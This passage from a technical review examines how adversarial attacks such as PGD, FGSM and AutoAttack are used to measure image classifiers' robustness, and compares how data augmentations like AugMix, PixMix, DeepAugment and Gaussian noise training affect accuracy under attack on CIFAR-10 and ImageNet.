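| Step | Changes (u, v) | Rise in loss | Gradient there |
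|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | (5, 2) |
| 1 | (3, 3) | 12 | (2, −1) |
| 2 | (6, 0) | 30 | (5, −4) |
| 3 | (9, −3), cut to (8, −3) | 58 | |

At the clean picture, both entries of the gradient are positive, so both values go up by 3. The second entry then becomes negative, so the attack lowers the second value while still raising the first. The third step would take the first value to 9 levels above its clean value, so the projection cuts the increase to 8. The loss has now risen by 58, and the network gives the wrong answer.

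Attackers often start from a random point inside the budget instead of the clean picture, and the starting point can change the result. From (−5, 6), the gradient is (−1, 7), so the next step leads to (−8, 9), which the projection cuts to (−8, 8). The rise there is 40, and every further step ends at the same corner. This run fails even though a successful change exists within the budget. Attackers therefore usually repeat the attack from several random points and count the image as misclassified if any run succeeds.

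The number of steps also affects the score. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Mądry and colleagues trained their network against 7 steps of 2/255 and tested it with 20. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, tested with 50 steps of 2/255 from each of 10 random starts. An attack can also have too few steps, or steps too small, to use its full budget. Ten steps of 0.5/255 from the clean picture change a pixel value by at most 5/255, which is less than the 8/255 allowed.

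### FGSM and gradient masking

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is PGD with a single step of size ε from the clean picture:

$$x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to change GoogLeNet's answer. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that FGSM is designed to be fast rather than to find the best possible change. In the two-value example, FGSM raises both values by 8, which makes the loss 8 lower than on the clean picture. An FGSM test would count this picture as robust, although PGD defeats it in only three steps.

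Real networks show the same gap. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps.

The gap can be far wider if training has distorted the gradient. Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples that each started from the clean image. It classified 85.18% of clean images correctly and 0.00% under PGD. They call this catastrophic overfitting, because the network has adapted only to the weak attack. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows a training run in which accuracy under FGSM suddenly jumped at around the 13th pass through the training images, while accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed.

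Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explain why in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. A network can lower its loss on one-step attacks by becoming robust, or by making the loss curve so sharply near each image that the gradient points towards harmless changes. They tested an ImageNet network trained on one-step attacks. One-step attacks computed from its own gradient caused errors on 26.6% of the images, while attacks computed on a different, undefended network and copied over caused errors on 36.3%. Using the network's own gradient should have made the attack stronger, so that gradient must have been misleading.

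This is a case of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist nearby but the gradient does not lead to them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on it. They broke six of those completely and one partly. The causes of the masking included operations with no usable derivative, random changes to the picture at test time, and calculations so deep that the gradient vanished or exploded.

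AugMix, DeepAugment, Stylized-ImageNet and Gaussian noise add nothing of this kind, because they act only during training and produce an ordinary network. But FGSM training also produces an ordinary network, and that network's gradient can still be misleading. A positive FGSM score for an augmented network could therefore reflect either real resistance or a poor gradient, and only a stronger attack can distinguish the two.

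Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking:

- a one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack
- an attack without access to the gradient succeeds more often than one with access
- an attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed
- a larger budget does not make the attack more successful

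Mądry and colleagues cite a paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban that reported 70% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.7. With any budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture the same uniform grey, and the classifier can then only guess, so the reported accuracy was high only because FGSM is a weak attack.

*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed with a counterexample that a network can pass all five checks and still have masked gradients. The checks are still useful, though. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found a loss surface so spiky that plain gradient steps were unlikely to succeed, and two existing tests would have exposed the problem.

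### The four parts of AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with settings fixed so that the result does not depend on how well someone tuned PGD.

Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size over 100 steps. It starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole budget. At set checkpoints, if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and resumes from the best picture so far. This guards against using a fixed step that is too long to settle on a maximum or too short to reach one.

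The two versions differ in the loss they try to raise. One uses cross-entropy, the ordinary training loss, which is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. This loss fails on very confident networks. Suppose the class scores are 10 for the correct class and 6 and 2 for two others, which gives p ≈ 0.98. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change the network's decisions, but the probabilities of the wrong classes become too small for the computer's usual number format and round to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, so the attack has no direction to follow.

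The other version uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where the logits z are the raw class scores:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

The numerator is the score of the correct class y minus the highest score among the other classes, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. In the example, the loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5 both before and after the multiplication. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, one at a time.

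The third attack, FAB, comes from an earlier paper, Croce and Hein (2019), *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. PGD looks for the highest loss within a fixed budget, but FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. It treats the boundary between the correct class c and a rival class l as flat and estimates the distance to it. With f for the class scores and an ℓ2 budget, the estimate is

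$$\frac{|f_l(x)-f_c(x)|}{\|\nabla f_l(x)-\nabla f_c(x)\|_2}$$

If the correct class leads by 2 and the difference between the two gradients has length 5, the boundary should be about 2/5 = 0.4 away, inside the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. Real boundaries curve, so FAB moves to the estimated point and estimates again, staying close to the original picture. Whenever it finds a misclassified picture, it moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and searches for a smaller change. Multiplying the scores by 100 doesn't affect the estimate, because the lead and the gradient difference both grow by the same factor. FAB can therefore succeed on overconfident networks where cross-entropy fails, but it still needs a usable gradient.

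Square Attack, by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), uses no gradients. Its ℓ∞ version first adds vertical stripes to the picture, shifting each colour value up or down by ε. It then picks a square at a random position, sets the colours inside it to ε above or below their original values, and queries the network for new class scores. It keeps the change only if the correct class's lead has shrunk. The squares get smaller as the search goes on, and AutoAttack allows 5,000 queries. Square Attack is usually the weakest of the four attacks on CIFAR-10, but misleading gradients don't affect it.

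Croce and Hein tested dozens of published networks this way. The table gives four of their CIFAR-10 results, for networks by Mądry and colleagues, Pang and colleagues, Wang and Zhang, and Xiao and colleagues. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255 for the first three and almost the same, 0.031, for the last.

| Network | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
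| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.82% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

Attacking the network of Pang and colleagues with the cross-entropy loss barely lowers its accuracy, but attacking it with the DLR loss fools it on every image. FAB found no adversarial examples for the network of Xiao and colleagues, while Square Attack fooled it more often than any of the gradient attacks did.

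These results also show that a conjecture by Mądry and colleagues does not hold for networks in general. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual pictures, found that the runs ended at very similar losses, and inferred that no attack based on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. This is nearly true of their own network, where the four scores in the table differ little except for Square Attack's.

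### Scoring 1,000 images

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. To save time, each attack runs only on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. Suppose a network classifies 940 of 1,000 clean images correctly. The last column shows how many would stay correct if each attack ran alone on all 940.

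| Attack | Images it receives | Images it defeats | Images left | Left if run alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 940 | 600 | 340 | 340 |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | 340 | 150 | 190 | 220 |
| FAB | 190 | 20 | 170 | 230 |
| Square | 170 | 10 | 160 | 550 |

The adversarial accuracy is 160 out of 1,000, or 16.0%. The 60 images that the network misclassified before any attack also count as failures. The strongest single attack would have given 22.0%, and the average over the four would have been 33.5%. The combined score is lower because the attacks succeed on partly different images. Wang and Zhang's network also scored lower under all four attacks (26.93%) than under the strongest one alone (29.10%).

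### Why the score is only an upper bound

An image is not robust if an attack finds an altered version within the budget that the network mislabels. A failed attack doesn't prove that the image is robust, because a better attack might succeed, so adversarial accuracy is only an upper bound on the true share of robust images.

A score near zero is conclusive at its budget, even if the attack was weak. If twenty steps of PGD reduce a network's accuracy to 0.3%, AutoAttack cannot raise that figure on the same images. Only a little uncertainty remains about images outside the test. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen images is still classified correctly under attack, the true share among all such images is very probably below 0.3%.

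A small positive score is much less reliable. AutoAttack gave the network of Xiao and colleagues 18.50%, compared with the 52.4% its designers had reported. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, then ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, and the score fell to 7.40%. Croce and Hein also measured lower accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 networks without random components, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them.

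How far a positive score might still fall depends on the network. For the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, the best two results from years of attacks were only 0.03 points apart, so its 44% is probably close to the true value. A score of 5% from a short PGD run on a network without adversarial training has not been tested by years of attacks.

A lower bound would guarantee a minimum level of robustness, but a useful one is hard to get. Computing the exact value is NP-hard (no known method is fast in every case), even for networks with a single layer. Certified methods prove that no change within the budget can alter the classifier's answer, but their bounds are often far below the true value unless certification was part of training.

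RobustBench deals with the problem by excluding networks whose gradients are generally zero, networks that behave randomly, and networks that run an optimization loop on each image. An ordinary network trained with any of the four augmentations has none of these properties. The software also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks, since that suggests masking. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

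### Why the budget must be stated

If a network scores the correct class above all others, a small enough change to the image will not alter its prediction. Every useful classifier therefore has an adversarial accuracy above zero at some tiny ε, so "near zero" accuracy is meaningful only with a stated norm, ε and dataset.

A score of zero can also hide an improvement. Suppose the nearest misclassified images to five pictures are 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 1.2 and 1.8 brightness levels away in the ℓ∞ norm, and an augmentation doubles every distance.

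| ε | Before | After doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | 60% | 80% |
| 1/255 | 40% | 60% |
| 2/255 | 0% | 40% |
| 4/255 | 0% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 0% |

The augmentation seems to have helped a great deal at 2/255 and not at all at 8/255, and both readings are correct at their own budgets. Real networks can be just as sensitive to the choice of budget. One CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's tests scored 42.55% under AutoAttack at 4/255 and 6.36% at 8/255. For this reason, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) plots accuracy against the budget instead of reporting a few chosen points. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends extending the curve until the attack succeeds on every image, which also helps reveal a broken attack.

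RobustBench's fixed budgets (ℓ∞ 8/255 and ℓ2 0.5 for CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 4/255 for ImageNet) make scores comparable. Earlier research chose these budgets to be small enough that the correct label should not change. They are still in use. For example, *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a software toolkit, runs AutoAttack at 4/255 on the 5,000 ImageNet images that RobustBench supplies.

The effect of an ℓ2 budget also depends on image size. A budget of 0.5 can change every value of a CIFAR-10 image by a little over two levels, but a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so the same budget can change each one by only about a third of a level. Testing a network at ℓ2 0.5 on ImageNet is therefore much milder than testing it at the ImageNet standard of ℓ∞ 4/255, which permits changes with a Euclidean length of up to about 6.1.

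## Controlled comparisons: the same network with and without the augmentation

The most direct way to measure how an augmentation affects robustness to attack is to train one network design twice on the same photographs, once with the augmentation and once without, and then attack both networks in the same way. Four research groups published such comparisons between 2019 and 2021. Their attack budgets range from a quarter of one brightness level to about 13 levels on colour photographs, so scores from different groups are not directly comparable. Two training runs of the same design can also differ slightly by chance, so a gain of a few tenths of a point is weak evidence.

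### AugMix and PixMix on small images

*PIXMIX* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) compares the most training methods. The researchers wanted one augmentation that would improve several kinds of reliability together, including corruption accuracy, adversarial accuracy and the ability to detect images that belong to none of the known classes.

PixMix blends training photographs with pictures that have intricate structure but belong to no class. These pictures are 14,230 fractals from DeviantArt, an art-sharing website, and 4,700 feature visualizations. A feature visualization is an image computed to make a chosen neuron in a trained network respond as strongly as possible. It usually looks like a dense, repeating pattern.

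Half the time, the program first applies a simple edit to the photograph, such as a rotation. Either way, it then mixes in up to four pictures, one after another, each of which is a freshly edited copy of the photograph or a picture from the collection. It combines each one with the image so far by weighted addition or by a kind of multiplication that resembles a geometric mean. The result keeps the photograph's label.

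For CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the team trained a Wide ResNet-40-4 for 100 passes through the training images. They attacked each network with 20 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The rival methods included AugMix and five others:

- Cutout blanks out a square patch of the picture.
- Mixup averages two photographs and their labels.
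- CutMix pastes a patch of one photograph into another and mixes the labels in proportion.
- AutoAugment applies combinations of simple edits that an automatic search found to raise clean accuracy.
- Outlier Exposure trains the network to be unsure about a large set of unrelated pictures.

The paper reports errors, which the table converts to accuracies.

| Training | CIFAR-10, corruption accuracy | CIFAR-10, adversarial accuracy | CIFAR-100, corruption accuracy | CIFAR-100, adversarial accuracy |
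|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.6% | 8.7% | 50.0% | 3.2% |
| Cutout | 74.1% | 4.0% | 48.5% | 1.5% |
| Mixup | 79.0% | 6.7% | 52.0% | 2.6% |
| CutMix | 73.5% | 7.9% | 48.5% | 3.0% |
| AutoAugment | 77.8% | 4.9% | 53.0% | 1.9% |
| Outlier Exposure | 74.9% | 7.1% | 49.7% | 3.0% |
| AugMix | 87.6% | 13.2% | 64.6% | 4.4% |
| PixMix | 90.5% | 17.9% | 69.5% | 7.1% |

On CIFAR-10, AugMix cut the corruption error from 26.4% to 12.4%, a reduction of more than half, but cut the error under PGD only from 91.3% to 86.8%, a reduction of about one-twentieth. PixMix removed nearly two-thirds of the errors on corrupted images and a tenth of those under attack. The difference was larger on CIFAR-100, where AugMix raised accuracy by 14.6 points on corrupted images and 1.2 points under attack.

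The other five methods all gave lower adversarial accuracy than ordinary training on both datasets. Two of them, Mixup and AutoAugment, also raised corruption accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than four points, so better corruption accuracy does not guarantee better adversarial accuracy.

Steadier predictions under small random changes don't guarantee much robustness to adversarial attacks. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Hendrycks and colleagues, AugMix and PixMix each halved the rate at which predictions change between neighbouring frames, from 3.4% to 1.7%. An attack that changed pixel values by at most two brightness levels still made both networks misclassify more than four in five images.

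For fairness, the team trained the AugMix network in this comparison without the consistency loss (JSD), which at least triples the memory each batch needs. The 13.2% therefore doesn't measure the loss's effect under attack.

Twenty steps of PGD is also a fairly modest test, and a stronger attack could lower every figure in the table. A gain might in principle come from PGD's weakness against overconfident networks. Here that weakness would more probably have favoured the baseline, because its confidence matched its accuracy less closely than PixMix's did.

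Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021) tested AugMix against a stronger attack at the same budget in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*. They trained 50-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 with and without AugMix as comparisons for their own method, which adds a worst-case search to training. They attacked the networks with AutoAttack plus MultiTargeted, a version of PGD that aims at the wrong classes one at a time. At 2/255, the ordinary network scored 0.85% and the AugMix network scored 1.53%.

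Both figures are far below the 8.7% and 13.2% that Hendrycks and colleagues measured. The network design, training schedule and attack all differ, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from each. But the gain shrinks from 4.5 points to 0.7, so it would be unwise to treat the larger gain as a property of AugMix in general. The same caution applies to PixMix's 17.9%.

### Pictures that help with corruptions and pictures that help under attack

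PixMix's gain under attack is about twice AugMix's on CIFAR-10 and about three times AugMix's on CIFAR-100. Hendrycks and colleagues retrained the CIFAR-100 network with different collections of mixing pictures, and the results give some idea of where the gain comes from.

| Pictures mixed into the photographs | Corruption accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 50.0% | 3.2% |
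| Only edited copies of the same photograph | 65.9% | 3.3% |
| Black-and-white fractals (FractalDB) | 66.1% | 1.8% |
| 300,000 random photographs | 65.5% | 5.3% |
| Colour fractals | 67.7% | 4.5% |
| Feature visualizations | 69.7% | 8.5% |
| Colour fractals and feature visualizations (PixMix) | 69.5% | 7.1% |
| Feature visualizations of the network in training | 68.6% | 9.4% |

Every mixture raised corruption accuracy by 15 to 20 points, but the choice of pictures mattered much more for accuracy under attack. Mixing a photograph with edited copies of itself, which is close to what AugMix does, raised accuracy by 15.9 points on corruptions and 0.1 points under PGD. Mixing in black-and-white fractals raised corruption accuracy slightly more, but reduced the ordinary network's already low adversarial accuracy by almost half.

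Feature visualizations did best under attack, and the highest score came from a variant that computes new ones for the network being trained. This may be because feature visualization usually follows the gradient of a neuron's activation with respect to the pixels, much as an attack follows the gradient of the loss. Training on such images therefore exposes the network to some of the fine patterns that networks respond to strongly, although those patterns were not designed to cause errors. This would explain why the ranking under attack differs from the ranking on corruptions, but it is an inference from a handful of training runs, and the variant's advantage over fixed visualizations is less than one point.

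The best of these networks still misclassified more than 90% of the attacked images. The variant reached 9.4% adversarial accuracy, but its corruption accuracy was slightly lower than that of standard PixMix. It is also much slower to train because it computes new visualizations at every step.

### DeepAugment nearly doubles the distance to the nearest error

DeepAugment on CIFAR-10 produced the largest gain from any of the four augmentations in these comparisons. Calian and colleagues used the original DeepAugment code to make altered copies of the CIFAR-10 training images, with one copy per image in one version and ten in another. They tested with AutoAttack and MultiTargeted at three ℓ∞ budgets and at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

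| Training | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy | ℓ∞ 1/255 | ℓ∞ 2/255 | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.77% | 74.83% | 24.23% | 0.85% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| AugMix | 96.05% | 86.87% | 28.48% | 1.53% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| DeepAugment, one copy | 94.27% | 88.33% | 55.18% | 14.43% | 0.28% | 0.55% |
| DeepAugment, ten copies | 95.57% | 91.70% | 64.72% | 21.35% | 0.70% | 1.56% |
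| DeepAugment, ten copies, and AugMix | 95.21% | 91.89% | 55.58% | 17.07% | 0.49% | 1.16% |

The figures come from an earlier version of the paper. Calian and colleagues later retrained the CIFAR-10 networks with larger batches, and the ordinary network's corruption accuracy was lower, at 70.6%, so figures from the two versions are not interchangeable.

DeepAugment with ten copies raises adversarial accuracy by 40 points at 1/255 and by 20 at 2/255, but almost no gain remains at 4/255. An increase in the distance from each image to its nearest error accounts for all of this. If an augmentation exactly doubled that distance, the augmented network would score 24.23% at 2/255 and 0.85% at 4/255, which are the ordinary network's scores at 1/255 and 2/255. The measured values are 21.35% and 0.70%, so DeepAugment seems to have nearly doubled the distance, at least as measured by these attacks.

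That effect is real, because it survived a strong set of attacks and clean accuracy hardly changed, but it is much too small for the usual budget of 8/255. The same network must score 0.70% or less at that budget, while the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44%. An augmentation would need to multiply the ordinary network's distances by about eight to reach even 24%.

At the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the DeepAugment network scores 1.56% and the ordinary network scores zero. At a budget of 1.0, all the networks in the table score zero.

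Adding AugMix to DeepAugment lowered adversarial accuracy at every perturbation budget where DeepAugment alone scored above zero, by nine points at 1/255 and four at 2/255. Corruption accuracy rose slightly, so choosing between the two networks by corruption accuracy would favor the one that is easier to attack.

Better accuracy on noisy images may explain part of DeepAugment's advantage. The ordinary network misclassified 58.3% of the CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise. AugMix reduced this to 26.2%, DeepAugment with one copy to 12.1%, and DeepAugment with ten copies to 9.0%, and they rank in the same order under attack. But adding AugMix to the ten copies lowered the noise error to 8.8% while adversarial accuracy fell, so accuracy on noisy images can't be the whole explanation.

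### ImageNet, including SIN

The gains almost disappear on full-sized photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with each of several methods, including AugMix, SIN and PixMix, and attacked the networks with the same 2/255 budget. All of them fell to zero accuracy, so the paper leaves adversarial accuracy out of its ImageNet tables.

SIN had the best rendition accuracy of the networks in the main ImageNet comparison, 41.5% against 36.2% for ordinary training, and it lowered the mCE from 78.2 to 70.9. If a network's reliance on texture were the main reason that small attacks succeed, SIN should have helped against them, but it did not help at this budget. The result leaves open whether SIN helps against changes well below 2/255.

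Calian and colleagues tested smaller budgets on ImageNet, though without SIN. To save computation, they trained their ResNet-50 on images reduced to 128 by 128 pixels and tested it at the standard 224 by 224. Their attack was PGD with 100 steps and 10 restarts.

| Training | mCE | Rendition accuracy | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ∞ 1/255 | ℓ∞ 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.4 | 18.0% | 14.81% | 0.25% | 0.01% |
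| AugMix | 77.1 | 19.2% | 12.79% | 0.20% | 0.01% |
| DeepAugment | 73.0 | 21.7% | 17.75% | 0.44% | 0.01% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 70.1 | 22.3% | 16.07% | 0.35% | 0.01% |

At 2/255, every network classified about one attacked image in ten thousand correctly. At 1/255, DeepAugment raised accuracy from 0.25% to 0.44%. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy by 31 points with one altered copy of each image and by 40 with ten. DeepAugment's benefit under attack therefore does not carry over from small images to large ones, although its benefit on corrupted images does.

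The ℓ2 column makes the networks look more robust than they are, because a budget of 0.5 is very mild for images of this size. The ordinary network already has 14.81% accuracy under this attack. DeepAugment raised that by 2.9 points, and AugMix lowered it by 2.0. Calian and colleagues write that networks trained with AugMix or DeepAugment have close to zero accuracy under ℓ2 attacks on both datasets and some resistance to ℓ∞ attacks. The ℓ2 claim is right for CIFAR-10, but for ImageNet at these budgets their table shows the opposite pattern, with accuracies of 13% to 18% under ℓ2 attacks and almost zero under ℓ∞ attacks.

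The broadest claim in *PIXMIX*, that the method is the first to "substantially improve all existing safety measures", holds only in part. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, no measure got worse and adversarial accuracy about doubled. But "substantially" is generous, because the network still misclassifies 82% of CIFAR-10 images and 93% of CIFAR-100 images when attacked at a quarter of the usual budget. On ImageNet, the paper says that PixMix beats ordinary training on all safety measures, but this is true only of the measures in its tables, since adversarial accuracy was zero with and without PixMix.

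### Gaussian noise at a quarter of a brightness level

Gaussian noise augmentation does give a clear gain in adversarial robustness on ImageNet, at perturbation budgets too small for an ordinary image file to store. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with noise on half of each batch. Of the noise levels they tried, a standard deviation of about 0.5 worked best, which is very heavy noise for pixel values between 0 and 1. Accuracy on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. With the three noise corruptions left out, it rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, so the benefit extended to other kinds of corruption.

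The team also trained a classifier with adversarial noise training (ANT). In this method, a second, very small network turns random numbers into noise and learns which distribution of noise values confuses the classifier most, while the classifier learns to classify images correctly despite that noise. Training also reuses old versions of the noise network so that the classifier can still handle earlier kinds of noise. In the version that the team attacked, the noise network treats every pixel position separately and doesn't use the image as input. It can find the worst kind of noise, but it can't tailor a change to a particular image as PGD does.

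Rusak and colleagues then attacked the networks in the ℓ∞ norm using PGD with 200 steps and a budget of 0.001, about a quarter of 1/255 and a sixteenth of the usual ImageNet budget. For the ℓ2 norm they used DDN, which searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, with a budget of 0.125. Going from 100 to 200 steps made no significant difference, which suggests that the attacks were close to full strength.

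| Training, ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 0.125 | ℓ∞ 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2% | 41.1% | 18.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 75.3% | 49.0% | 28.1% |
| ANT | 75.7% | 50.1% | 28.6% |
| Adversarial training | 60.5% | 58.1% | 58.5% |

Training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy under attack by eight points in one norm and ten in the other, without lowering clean accuracy. The attacks were mild enough that the adversarially trained network lost only about two points from its clean accuracy under either one. The ordinary network lost 57 points to a change of a quarter of a level, and Calian and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.25% at a full level (1/255). These two ordinary networks were trained differently, but together they show how quickly accuracy falls between a budget of zero and 1/255, and how little room an augmentation has to show a gain at any larger budget.

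Rusak and colleagues ran the attacks to check that noise training had not made the network more vulnerable, and the results support that conclusion. They did not present the gain as a defence.

In their comparison with Gaussian noise training, ANT made the network tolerate almost twice as much random noise but only slightly more resistant to attack. For each test image, the team added noise in a random direction and increased it until the network made a mistake. The median length of the noise at that point was 39.0 for the ordinary network, 74.8 after Gaussian training and 136.7 after ANT. Under attack, ANT gained 1.1 points over Gaussian training in the ℓ2 norm and 0.5 in the ℓ∞ norm.

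On the ordinary network, half of the images withstand Gaussian noise of length 39.0, but fewer than half withstand an attack of length 0.125, about 300 times shorter.

Results were much better on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale handwritten digits. The same team attacked with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 and an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, using 100 steps each. Training with Gaussian noise raised adversarial accuracy from 55.8% to 73.6% under the ℓ∞ attack and from 73.2% to 89.2% under the ℓ2 attack. ANT reached 76.3% and 90.4%, respectively.

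Goodfellow and colleagues found that training with random noise gave their digit network almost no protection, but they used a perturbation budget of 0.25 and different noise. The budget alone could explain much of the disagreement. Digits are also unusually easy to protect, since nearly every pixel is close to black or white and a network can learn to ignore small departures from either. Brightness values in photographs aren't separated this way, so the ImageNet results are the better guide to how noise training affects photograph classifiers.

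Rusak and colleagues also measured SIN and AugMix networks on ImageNet-C, and their highest corruption accuracy, 52.6%, came from combining SIN with ANT. They attacked only the networks in the table above, so their experiment does not show how SIN behaves at these very small budgets.

### What the claim of independence rests on

Laugros and colleagues concluded that adversarial robustness and robustness to common perturbations are independent, the strongest conclusion drawn from a controlled comparison. They tested this by attacking a network trained on common perturbations and by giving corrupted images to adversarially trained networks.

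They worked with five broad groups of ImageNet classes (birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish), each with 10,000 images. The reported scores are for an 18-layer ResNet, and a 50-layer one led to the same conclusions. They wanted a set of perturbations that would cover what happens to camera images in practice without counting any kind twice. They began with 17 and dropped JPEG compression and coarse rounding of pixel values because these hardly affected the network. They kept only one noise and one blur because a network trained on one kind of noise also handled other kinds, and the same was true of blur.

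Ten perturbations remained: Gaussian noise, periodic interference, blocked-out patches, blur, contrast loss, and changes of brightness, colour, position, rotation and orientation (a vertical flip). The team trained one network on all ten and called it fully augmented. They measured robustness as accuracy on altered images divided by accuracy on clean ones, so a score of 1 means no loss. The average score over the ten perturbations rose from 0.85 to 0.97.

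Each image received a random attack budget between about 1.3/255 and 12.8/255. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and a version of each that targets the class the network considers least likely. In one setting, the attacker used the network's own gradient. In the other, the attacker computed the changes on a VGG, which has a different architecture, and applied them to the images shown to the network being tested.

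| Attack | Own gradient, ordinary | Own gradient, fully augmented | Copied, ordinary | Copied, fully augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| FGSM, least likely class | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| PGD | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| PGD, least likely class | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The two networks differ by at most 0.02 under every attack. Training on ten kinds of perturbation brought no benefit, even under FGSM, the weaker attack.

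The scores in the two own-gradient columns are so close to zero that a modest gain, like the one DeepAugment made at 1/255 and lost by 4/255, would not show up. Scores under the copied attacks were around 0.7, which left plenty of room for improvement, but the fully augmented network did no better. However, copied attacks are a narrower test because they succeed only where two networks share a weakness. The evidence is good that this training did not help at budgets above about one brightness level, but there is little evidence about smaller budgets.

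The opposite direction is less convincing. Four adversarially trained networks averaged 0.84 or 0.85 on the ten common perturbations, the same as the ordinary network's 0.85. But the averages conceal large changes that cancel out. These are the scores for the network trained on PGD examples:

| Perturbation | Ordinary | Trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.94 |
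| Interference | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Contrast loss | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Shifted position | 0.89 | 0.81 |

Adversarial training helped a lot with noise and blur but hurt with contrast, brightness and position. Scores on the other four perturbations changed by 0.03 or less. The two kinds of robustness are therefore related, but the direction of the relation depends on the perturbation. The two networks had similar averages because the team kept only one noise and one blur. If they had included three noises and four blurs, as ImageNet-C does, and each had behaved like the one they tested, the ordinary network would have averaged 0.83 and the PGD network 0.88. The experiment would then have suggested that adversarial training helps with common perturbations.

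The average differed again with other networks and another set of corruptions. Rusak and colleagues tested an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C and measured a corruption accuracy of 29.1%, ten points below the ordinary network. Most of that gap comes from its lower clean accuracy. Dividing by clean accuracy, as Laugros and colleagues do, gives about 0.48 for the adversarially trained network and 0.52 for the ordinary one. The effect again depended on the corruption. Accuracy fell from 45.8% to 5.8% in fog and from 39.1% to 7.8% with reduced contrast, but rose from 44.8% to 53.4% on pixelated images.

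"Independent" is therefore too strong a word for what Laugros and colleagues found. Their experiment supports a claim in one direction only, that training on a broad set of common perturbations did not protect against attacks of ordinary size. Statistical independence also concerns how the two scores vary together across many networks, and they compared only six (one ordinary, one augmented and four adversarially trained).

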